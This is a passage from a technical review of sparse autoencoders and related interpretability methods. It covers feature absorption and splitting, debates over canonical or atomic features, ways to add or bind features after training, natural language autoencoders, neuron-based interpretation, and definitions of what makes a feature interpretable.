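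Feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over cases from a general one, is harder to notice. One Gemma Scope feature responds to most words that start with S, but not to "short". Another feature responds to "short". Its decoder direction contains only a small component of the "starts with S" direction, but it activates so strongly on "short" that it supplies about as much of that component as the general feature does on other words. Chanin and colleagues confirmed its role by removing it, which made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Removing it had no significant effect if they had already taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

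Sparsity causes absorption. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an SAE with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" needs both active on that word. If the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can reconstruct the word equally well with one active feature. The loss therefore favors absorption wherever one concept implies another. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark that scores absorption, gives the example of "pig", which implies "mammal". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and they doubt that changing the number of features or the sparsity can eliminate it.

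Absorption makes a feature's name less reliable. A person who sees the S feature respond to dozens of words that start with S will reasonably call it "starts with S", but the feature will not respond to a handful of S words that nobody checked. If the concept were deception, a monitor that relied on the feature could miss the same kinds of cases every time.

### Canonical units and meta-SAEs

Splitting raises the question of whether some dictionary size is the right one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) define a canonical set of features as one that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its features cannot be broken into smaller parts. They argue that small SAEs are not complete and large SAEs are not atomic.

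To test completeness, they moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, using eight SAEs for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. If an added feature improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it made reconstruction worse, it duplicated information that the smaller SAE already represented. Both kinds of feature were common. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in the SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. A larger SAE therefore adds new concepts as well as dividing those of a smaller one.

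Larger SAEs can also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six features can give each color and each shape its own feature, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine features can instead have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The nine-feature SAE is sparser and reconstructs equally well, but it has no feature for "blue".

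Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a language model's activations. Theirs had 2,304 features and broke 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE into an average of about four parts each. The feature for Albert Einstein broke into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test on 1,000 features, a language model read the explanations of a feature's parts and had to pick the explanation of the whole feature from five options. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

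This is good evidence that features share interpretable parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are more basic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The parts also closely resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so they could depend on size in the same way. Leask and colleagues do not claim to have found canonical units, and they advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

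### The training text

Both the amount and the content of the text used to train an SAE affect which concepts it learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activations with versions trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million activations gave reconstruction close to that of the full version, but only 2% of the features strictly matched features in the full version. At 50 million activations, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's concepts would stay the same with more training data.

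The training text determines which concepts an SAE can tell apart. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine an SAE trained on text in which profession and gender are strongly correlated. A feature that links the two may work differently on text without that correlation, so editing it to reduce gender bias could fail there.

Suppose, for example, that a language model represents "doctor" as (1, 0) and "male" as (0, 1), and every doctor in the SAE's training text is a man. Every mention of a doctor then gives the activation (1, 1). A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs this perfectly, so a second feature would not improve the reconstruction. For a female doctor, whose activation is (1, 0), the best reconstruction this feature can give is (0.5, 0.5), which is equal parts "doctor" and "male". Explanations of the feature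 that mention only doctors or only men would fit the training text equally well, but both would be incomplete.

Lee and colleagues' case is hypothetical, but they also cite a real one from 2024. Kissane and colleagues used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, then found that it did not carry over when the same model read ordinary web text.

### The case for atomic features

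The results so far suggest that an SAE's list of concepts depends heavily on its training setup. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single underlying list may still exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a very long list of atoms. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough different combinations, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer entries could describe them exactly only by sometimes using at least twice as many features at once.

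Real SAEs have fewer features than there are atoms, so the central result from Peng and colleagues concerns dictionaries that are too small. They prove that a well-trained SAE with m features and suitable sparsity recovers every atom whose frequency is at least a constant times T(m), the combined frequency of all atoms except the m most common. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the SAE also recovers less common atoms. They illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. A single word for the pair would be convenient but awkward for describing a tree on its own, so a good small vocabulary still includes "tree" and "sidewalk".

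They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in SAEs of all five larger sizes. They also trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, and these shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data varies most, the shared portion was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

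Peng and colleagues also explain splitting as a temporary stage. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat":

- With one feature to spare, an SAE learns a mixture that is active on all pets.
- With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature covers pets in general.
- With three, it can learn all three atoms.

They found this pattern in features for words beginning with "a". The general feature was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab" in the SAE with 512 features, 24% in the one with 2,048, and 95% in the one with 131,072. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity limit may be the main cause of splitting.

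This may explain the compound features that Leask and colleagues found. Their GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 of 35 to 44 at every size, while Peng and colleagues raised the number of active features from 32 in their smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest. If so, the Einstein feature is a mixture that an SAE with more active features could separate.

The evidence for atoms is also incomplete. When Peng and colleagues break a small SAE's feature into atoms, they use features from their largest SAE as stand-ins, and an even larger SAE might split those too. Their largest SAEs for the two embedding models shared about 11,000 features, or 8%, when features were matched by how similarly they responded to text. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on the residual streams of language models, where most of the evidence against a single list comes from.

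### What both sides can accept

Some of the disagreement comes from counting differently. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs share a smaller proportion of their features across seeds, while Peng and colleagues predict that larger SAEs recover a larger number of atoms. The proportion of stable features can fall even as their number grows. For example, if an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of atoms that the theory guarantees grows with the square root of the dictionary size. An SAE with four times as many features is then guaranteed to recover twice as many atoms, which is half the proportion. This guarantee is only a minimum, and Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms in simulations.

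Both sides can also accept that a single SAE gives an incomplete list, and that some of its features recur reliably while others depend on the run. More frequently active features are more likely to recur, although Lim and colleagues show that frequency alone predicts recurrence only weakly. Both sides can accept that small or overly sparse SAEs merge and split concepts. They have to accept that no SAE can separate two concepts that always occur together in its training text, a case Peng and colleagues explicitly exclude from their theory.

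Studies still disagree about what happens as SAEs grow. Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs with more active features to converge on the atoms. But in TopK SAEs for language models, all three seed studies found that raising the number of active features made the dictionary less stable. A direct test would be to train large SAEs on a language model's residual stream with several seeds, increase the number of active features along with the dictionary size, and check whether the number of features common to all seeds keeps growing.

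## Adding, binding and replacing concepts after training

A trained SAE may have no feature for a concept its users care about, or may spread the concept over many features. Training a new SAE would produce a different dictionary, and users would have to explain its features from scratch. Overwriting a single feature wouldn't solve the problem either, because the other features were trained to work alongside it. Researchers have therefore developed ways to add features, tie features to chosen concepts, and adapt the language model to the SAE, and some have stopped using a learned dictionary altogether.

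### Adding features for a new domain

An SAE learns few features for concepts that are rare in its training text, even if the language model knows them well. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, propose a remedy called SAE Boost. They freeze the original SAE and train a second, smaller one on text from the new domain. The second SAE takes in the same activation x and learns to output the original SAE's reconstruction error,

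e = x − x_hat.

The second SAE is trained with the usual loss, but with e as the target in place of x. After training, both SAEs encode every activation, and the sum of their outputs is the new reconstruction. The second SAE has no decoder offset, so it adds nothing when none of its features is active.

Koriagin and colleagues tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B, with an original SAE trained on educational web pages. For each of three domains, they trained a second SAE on a billion tokens of unlabelled text. Each second SAE had 1,024 features and used about five per token, compared with about 50 for the original. The table shows explained variance, and the language model's prediction loss when reconstructions replace its activations.

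| Text | Explained variance, original SAE | With SAE Boost | Loss, original SAE | With SAE Boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 4.72 | 2.06 |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 2.46 | 2.28 |

On general text, explained variance stayed within 0.2 percentage points of its original 71.9%. A released SAE for Llama 3.1 8B also improved on Russian, but only from 65.7% to 71.3%.

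An alternative is to keep training the original SAE on the new text. This gave the best reconstruction of UN debates, with 85.0% of the variance explained. But on general text the figure fell from 71.9% to 51.5%, and L0 rose from 50 to 81. Koriagin and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when trained on new data. Explanations written for the old features might also no longer fit.

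A simpler method did nearly as well as SAE Boost. It adds 1,024 new features to the original SAE and trains only those, without first subtracting the original reconstruction. On Russian text it explained slightly more variance (74.1%), but it used 71 features per token, compared with 62 for SAE Boost, and lost about one percentage point on general text. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from freezing the old features, while training on the original SAE's reconstruction error seems mainly to keep the number of active features down.

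Even with the old features frozen, adding the second SAE could reduce explained variance on general text by up to 31% when it had trained on fewer than 100 million tokens, presumably because the new features were active where they were not needed.

Training new features on the original SAE's error also affects what they represent. Suppose a language model represents benzene with the direction (0.8, 0.6), and the original SAE has only a general science feature with the direction (1, 0). A mention of benzene with strength 2 gives the activation (1.6, 1.2). The original SAE reconstructs (1.6, 0), leaving an error of (0, 1.2), so the new feature learns the direction (0, 1). Together, the two features reconstruct the activation exactly. But the new feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to the model's direction for benzene, and steering with it would add only the part of the concept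 that the original SAE missed.

The new features seem to be interpretable. Koriagin and colleagues had a language model use each feature's explanation to pick out the passages on which the feature is active. The average score was 0.75 for the chemistry features and 0.67 for a sample of the original features. However, they tested the chemistry features on chemistry text and the original features on web pages, so part of the difference may come from the text.

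### Stitching features from another SAE

Features can also come from a larger, already trained SAE. Leask and colleagues call this stitching and used it to test completeness. It requires no further training, and the old features keep their weights, but the user has to leave out new features that duplicate old ones.

Koriagin and colleagues tested a different kind of stitching. They trained a copy of the original SAE on the new domain, found the 1,024 features whose directions had changed most, and inserted those into the original. Explained variance on UN debates rose only slightly, to 70.3%, compared with 77.4% for SAE Boost, and inserting the features for all three domains at once lowered it below the original SAE's level. They suggest that the inserted features were still largely adapted to general text. The result is weak evidence about stitching from a larger SAE, whose additional features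 were new from the start.

### Binding features to labelled concepts

SAE Boost and stitching can fill gaps, but neither uses concept names, so neither guarantees a feature for any particular concept. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of named concepts and sets aside one feature, called a slot, for each. It first trains the whole SAE for reconstruction, then continues training with labelled examples and three additional loss terms. The first rewards the SAE when the labelled concept's slot is the strongest slot. The second penalizes correlations between the slots and the ordinary features. The third rewards slots whose strength helps predict the correct answer to a question.

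For their main test, Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people and on questions about six relations: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. The SAE had 10,000 ordinary features and six slots. They trained it on questions that used two wordings per relation and kept two others for testing.

They measured how often the strongest slot was the right one (16.7% by chance). They also tried to swap relations by raising the slot for a different relation and checking whether GPT-2 then gave the answer for that relation. In one case, GPT-2 had correctly answered a question about a birth date, and raising the university slot changed its answer to "Wesleyan University".

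| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right slot, test questions | 23.8% | 100% |
| Right slot, new wordings | 16.5% | 91.2% |
| Successful swaps | 4.0% | 84.7% |

Layer 6 gave the best results. Early layers mostly represent individual words, so the relation may not yet be available there. The success rate of swaps also depended on the steering strength, and was 54% at a strength of 1, 85% at 2 and 23% at 10. The paper's abstract gives a higher success rate of 94.8%.

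Yang and colleagues also estimated how many features represent each concept. For a concept c, let B_k be feature k's share of the total strength on examples of c. The effective number of features is

exp(−Σ B_k ln B_k),

which equals 1 if a single feature has all the strength and n if n features share it equally. With shares of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.4. An ordinary SAE used hundreds to thousands of features per concept, while AlignSAE used about one from the middle layers onward. The comparison overstates the improvement, because the formula for AlignSAE counts only the six slots. The result could never exceed six, and it would miss any trace of the concept in the 10,000 ordinary features.

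In an experiment without the penalty on correlations, the right slot was still the strongest on 69% of questions with new wordings, but only 4.6% of swaps succeeded. A slot can therefore identify a concept well but have little control over it. The ordinary features apparently still carried much of the information about the relation.

The gap was even wider for questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" With 20 relations, AlignSAE always identified the right one at each step, but at most 7.9% of swaps succeeded. An ordinary SAE did worse, with at most 2.7%. Yang and colleagues think changing one activation cannot redirect a computation that draws on many earlier tokens.

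In a larger test with 91 relations from a public database of facts, the right slot was strongest on 98.7% of training examples but only 75.7% of unfamiliar ones. All these tests used GPT-2 and questions built from templates, so it is unclear how well binding works for vaguer concepts in ordinary text.

The second stage of training changes all of the SAE's weights, including the ordinary features' weights, so explanations written after the first stage may no longer fit. Yang and colleagues also caution that the match between concepts and slots comes from the labels and may not reflect how GPT-2 organizes its knowledge. High accuracy shows that the concept can be read from the activation, as it would for any trained classifier.

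### Replacing weak features in image models

Concept Bottleneck SAEs add named concepts without retraining the features they keep. Kulkarni and colleagues developed them for image models, because their SAE lacked 27% to 45% of the ImageNet concepts they wanted. Only 28% of a list of 20,000 common English words had a match in the SAE.

The method first scores all 65,536 features on how interpretable they are and how well they steer a model. Only 19% scored above average on both. It keeps the best 30,000 features, freezes them, and adds a new feature for each requested concept that the kept features lack. The new features learn to restore the reconstruction accuracy lost through the deletions, to respond to their assigned concepts, and to shift the activation toward those concepts when someone raises the features' strength. Nobody has to label the images, because a version of CLIP rates how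 well each one matches each concept name.

The interpretability score compares how strongly a feature activates across many images with CLIP's ratings for each concept, and takes the best match. To measure steering, Kulkarni and colleagues switched on one feature at a time in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it to describe an image in one word. They compared that word with the feature's assigned concept.

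| Features | Interpretability | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All original | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Kept and new together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Most of the improvement in average interpretability comes from deleting weak features, which raises the average from 0.154 to 0.238 before the new features are counted. Including the new features slightly lowers the steering average. They are useful mainly because they represent concepts users asked for.

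The new features' high interpretability score also needs caution, because they learned to imitate one CLIP model's ratings and the score compares them with a larger CLIP model's ratings. If the two models make similar mistakes, a feature can score well by reproducing those mistakes. These results also don't show how well the method would work for text, where no equivalent of CLIP can simply rate how well each activation matches a concept.

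### Adapting the language model to the SAE

Inserting an SAE's reconstructions into a language model makes its predictions worse. Most researchers try to close this loss gap by improving the SAE, but Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, change the language model instead. They freeze the SAE, insert it into the model, and train small additions to the model's weights until its predictions resemble those it made without the SAE. They train on ordinary, unlabeled text.

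The additions use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer that used to compute Wx now computes

Wx + ABx,

where W stays fixed and training changes only the thin matrices A and B. If W is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, it has a million weights. A rank of 16 means that A is 1,000 by 16 and B is 16 by 1,000, so together they have 32,000.

With 15 million tokens of training, this method closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for the released Gemma Scope SAEs. Adapting only the layer just after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. The method helped most when several SAEs were in the model at once. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. The loss improved on average, but in one analysis predictions became worse on 37% of tokens.

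The effect on concepts depends on which layers change. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, so the SAE received the same activations as before and each feature was active on the same tokens with the same strength. Explanations of what activates a feature are therefore as good as they were, but explanations of how it affects the output may be worse, because later layers now use the feature differently.

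They also trained their own TopK SAE and adapted all the layers around it, including those before it. The autointerpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict a feature's behavior from its explanation, hardly changed, going from 0.832 to 0.830. The adaptation made the model easier to run with the SAE inserted but did not make the SAE's features easier to explain.

A smaller loss gap does not prove that the SAE captures more of the model's information, because the later layers may have learned to predict what the SAE leaves out. Chen and colleagues found that activations in the layers after the SAE moved slightly closer to those of the original model, which suggests that the adapted model does not work in a completely different way. They acknowledge that their method interprets a changed model, which makes it unsuitable for some uses of interpretability.

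### Attaching new models to an existing list

Researchers usually train and explain a new SAE for each new language model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) try to reuse one set of explanations across models. Their SAE has a single numbered list of features, which they call a shared dictionary, for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder weights and decoder directions, so feature 500, for example, has a different direction in each model but is meant to stand for the same concept in all four.

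Because the models divide text into tokens differently, an algorithm finds points at which all four have processed the same text. Each model's encoder then computes a code, and the SAE scales the four codes to equal length and adds them. The features with the largest totals become active in every model. In half of the training steps, the code from one randomly chosen model determines the active features, so that the SAE later works with one model at a time. Each model's code must also help reconstruct the other models' activations, which pushes each feature to carry the same information in all four models.

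SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs that Ognev and colleagues trained separately for each model. To attach a new model, they freeze everything learned so far and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and biases, using the features active for the original models as a guide. When they left out one of the four models and attached it later, it reached about 98% of the variance explained by its own separate SAE. An instruction-tuned version of Llama and Hunyuan-1.8B, a model from another company, slightly exceeded the variance explained by their separate SAEs.

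The evidence that the explanations carry over is weaker. Ognev and colleagues scored each one for clarity, meaning how well it identifies its feature, and required a score of at least 0.9 for most comparisons. Only 10.6% of explanation-model pairs passed. SAEs trained separately did no better, at 4.1% to 10.2%, so sharing is not the cause of the low pass rate. Because so few pairs passed, the scores in those comparisons come from a small, favorable selection of features. Explanations that passed in at least one model had an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models, so many of them seem to transfer.

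Scores for how strongly a feature influences the output agree less across models, with a correlation of only 0.48. Ognev and colleagues conclude that a shared feature may respond to similar text in two models while each model uses it somewhat differently. An explanation of what activates a feature is therefore safer to reuse in another model than an explanation of its effects.

### Describing activations in free text

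A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has no list of features to extend. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder and decoder with two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from those paragraphs alone. Ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) observes, and nobody has to name features afterwards.

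An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both start as copies of the language model under study, which stays unchanged. They are first trained on summaries, written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage, they explain 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor closely reproduce the original activation, while the reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

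An NLA can mention any concept that its verbalizer can put into words, including combinations that have no SAE feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used one to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

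Editing a description can also change the model's output. In one test, Claude was writing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activation. Claude then switched to words like "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Like SAE steering, the edit affects the model only while it runs.

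NLAs create a new problem for evaluation because they generate a new description for every activation, whereas an SAE feature has one explanation that researchers can test on thousands of passages. Each NLA description contains several claims, any of which may be false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared such claims with the input text, they found that a substantial share were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens.

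Reconstruction improved during training while the share of false claims stayed about the same, so good reconstruction is little evidence that a given claim is true. Deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Comparing claims with the input also cannot show whether the model has the beliefs or plans described.

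Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the full input would probably do well on their quantitative tests, so the tests don't show that the descriptions add anything to the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this with attributes that a text does not state, such as the native language of someone writing an essay in English. The study asked Qwen3-8B about such attributes in 32 different wordings. For almost all of them, the model answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions seem to make some information easier to report, but this doesn't show that Qwen uses that information when it writes.

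Whether an SAE can be reused after its model is fine-tuned is a question that also applies to NLAs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA loses little explained variance when applied to a lightly fine-tuned version of its model. As with SAEs, explained variance measures reconstruction, so the accuracy of the descriptions would need a separate test.

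### Returning to the model's own neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) challenges the view that made SAEs popular, that individual neurons are too polysemantic to interpret. The researchers, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks for each token.

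They argue that a neuron's strong activations matter most. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They then looked at which other parts of the model drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped strong activations with the same role into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Someone who looked only at the passages that activate a neuron might call it polysemantic even if the passages all involve the same computation.

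AI agents wrote the descriptions of neurons by running experiments on them. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Inserting these predictions in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

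Because neurons are part of the model, using them instead of SAE features avoids reconstruction error and a second training run whose seed could change the list of concepts. But this list is even harder to change than an SAE's dictionary, because adding or redefining a neuron means changing the language model. Some neurons also remain polysemantic, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge.

Their tests also leave room for doubt. They use random text for comparison, so a description like "Colorado" only has to separate passages about Colorado from unrelated ones, which is easier than separating them from passages about Utah. The 73% figure covers only strong activations, so it does not show how well the descriptions fit weaker ones. Weaker activations may matter little for average loss but could be important for a rare task.

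### Which methods adjust an existing concept

| Method | What training changes | Existing features | Effect on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE Boost | A second, smaller SAE | Unchanged | Adds |
| Stitching from a larger SAE | Nothing | Unchanged | Adds |
| Full fine-tuning | The whole SAE | All can change | Adjusts many at once |
| AlignSAE | The whole SAE | All can change | Binds chosen concepts to slots |
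| Concept Bottleneck SAE | The new features | More than half deleted, the rest unchanged | Removes and adds |
| LoRA around an SAE | Part of the language model | SAE weights unchanged | Can change effects on output |
| SharedSAE, attaching a model | The new model's encoder and decoder | Unchanged | Extends to another model |
| NLA | Two other language models | None | Replaces the list with text |
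| Neurons | Nothing | None | Replaces the list with neurons |

AlignSAE comes closest to redefining concepts deliberately. Its slots exist from the first stage of training, and the labels in the second stage determine what they stand for. A user who wanted "employer" to exclude past employers could relabel the examples and repeat the second stage, but this would retrain every other feature too.

Concept Bottleneck SAEs could in principle offer more control, at least over the concepts that users have added. The old features are frozen, and each new feature has its own term in the part of the loss that ties it to a concept name, so a user could change one name and retrain mainly that feature. However, the new features all help reconstruct activations, so retraining only one could make the reconstruction worse. Kulkarni and colleagues designed the method to add missing concepts, and their results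 do not establish that it can safely redefine a concept.

None of these methods offers a tested way to change the meaning of a concept that an SAE found without labels while leaving the other concepts unchanged. The user can instead add a better feature and ignore or delete the old one. That may be enough for steering or monitoring, but the new feature needs its own evaluation.

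## What it means for a feature to be interpretable

Researchers call a feature interpretable when they mean any of at least five things:

- The feature is monosemantic, so it responds to one coherent concept.
- A written explanation predicts when the feature is active.
- A person can tell passages that activate the feature from other passages without reading an explanation.
- Someone who understands the feature can predict how changing it will change the model's output.
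- The language model uses the feature's concept in its own computation.

These often go together, but each can hold while the next one fails.

### Where the meanings come apart

Suppose a feature responds to emails in one particular tone, between polite and impatient. The feature represents a single concept, but an explainer may describe it only as "polite emails", a description that poorly predicts when the feature is active.

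Suppose a feature is active on every word with a prime number of letters. That explanation predicts the feature's activity perfectly, but a person who sees only "the", "house" and "brought" will probably not notice what the words have in common.

A feature for river names would be easy to recognize from examples, but raising its strength might have different effects in different contexts. The model might write about rivers in a travel guide, start a new line in a poem, and hardly change its output in computer code.

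In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and compared the changes in the model's next-token scores. Few features changed the scores in one consistent direction. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects with some common structure, but usually along several directions. Features that help the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt mostly had scattered effects, as one would expect if the word to be copied keeps changing. One could still predict scattered effects like these in every context from a description such as "makes the model repeat whatever word followed the current one last time", even though no single direction would predict them.

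A predictable effect also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which an activation has three numbers, and the rest of the model adds the second and third and ignores the first. One prompt gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and the output 1, and another gives (0, 0, 0) and the output 0. A feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) has a strength of 1.41 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. Raising it to 1.41 on the second prompt adds (1, 1, 0) to the activation and changes the output to 1, as one would predict if the feature controlled the output. But the edit changes the output through the second number, which is zero on both prompts without the edit, while the model's own output of 1 on the first prompt comes from the third number.

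A feature can matter even if the model works without it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may use a feature but have other routes to the same result. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word, whose meaning is about as clear as a feature's can be. Removing such features significantly lowered the model's score for the word in 178 of the 208 layers tested. But in LlamaScope, a set of released SAEs for Llama 3.1, the word recovered to within a factor of two of its earlier rank 96% to 98% of the time. A feature's clear meaning is therefore weak evidence of how much the model depends on it.

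### Four outcomes and the evidence for them

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four outcomes that studies of SAEs often mix:

| Outcome | Question |
|---|---|
| Recoverability | Does the SAE find a structure that researchers have specified? |
| Semantic interpretability | Does a feature's description correctly predict its activity or effects, and rule out alternatives? |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does an explanation identify computations that the original model uses? |
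| Behavioral utility | Does the SAE help with a stated task, taking competing goals into account? |

Success in one is weak evidence of success in another. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared the interpretability scores of SAEs with how much selecting features improved their steering. The rank correlation was −0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Utility also depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one study that removes information about a text's language to improve multilingual search, and another that strengthens that information to make a model answer in a chosen language.

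They also grade the evidence for each kind of claim. The table shows their grades for evidence about a feature's description, using the example of an invented feature whose explanation is "chess openings".

| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Selected passages that activate the feature fit the description | The ten strongest passages are all about chess openings |
| Moderate | The description predicts activity on unseen passages, both active and inactive | It separates new passages about chess openings from passages about other subjects |
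| Stronger | The description also survives difficult cases and distinguishes the feature from similar ones | It correctly predicts no activity on chess endgames or openings in other board games |

Moderate evidence can leave a serious mistake undetected. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seemed to represent reasoning because they distinguished reasoning from other text. They then inserted a few words associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features. The explanation "reasoning" could still score well on unseen passages, because new examples of reasoning would usually contain the same words.

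The difficult cases used to test a feature should depend on its description. A feature described as representing the past tense should stay active when someone replaces "walked" with another past-tense verb, but a feature for the word "walked" should not. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore grade individual claims about a feature. The same feature can have strong evidence for its description and weak evidence for its role in the model.

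### Whether a meaning must fit into words

Lamsiyah and colleagues define semantic interpretability in terms of a description, and autointerpretability scores also depend on a written explanation, often a single sentence. A feature for emails that are half polite and half impatient would score badly, even though people might recognize the tone at once.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, reject the assumption that an interpretable feature's meaning must fit into a few words. They call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and so distinguish passages that activate it from passages that do not. They also see a practical problem with scoring features by their explanations. A low score may come from a bad explainer or a badly worded prompt, so the score alone isn't enough to tell whether the feature is uninterpretable.

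To test features without explanations, researchers read five short passages and tried to pick the one that did not activate the feature. Their average accuracy was 65% on 56 features from a small language model, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the features. People outside the research team might do worse.

The result supports the claim that people can recognize a feature's meaning without reading an explanation. The researchers may have silently formed a description while comparing the passages, so the result doesn't show that the meaning is hard to put into words. Descriptions are also still necessary for finding features. Someone looking for a deception feature among a million others needs text to search, and examples only help once they have found it.

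*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) identifies another problem with defining interpretability by prediction alone. The most accurate explanation of a feature would be a complete list of the inputs that activate it, but nobody would learn anything from such a list. An explanation must also be simple, and simplicity is harder to define than accuracy.

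Other researchers think the problem is our existing vocabulary. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that models have and people lack, such as a word for what a particular model treats as a "good" answer. A new word succeeds if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model, for instance to control its answers.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a model can use but that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. New words would not help with these. The paper treats it as a conjecture that AI systems have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behavior. If the conjecture is false, even a perfect SAE would leave important features unexplained. Those features would not count as interpretable under Paulo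 and Belrose's definition either, because it also requires a person to understand them.

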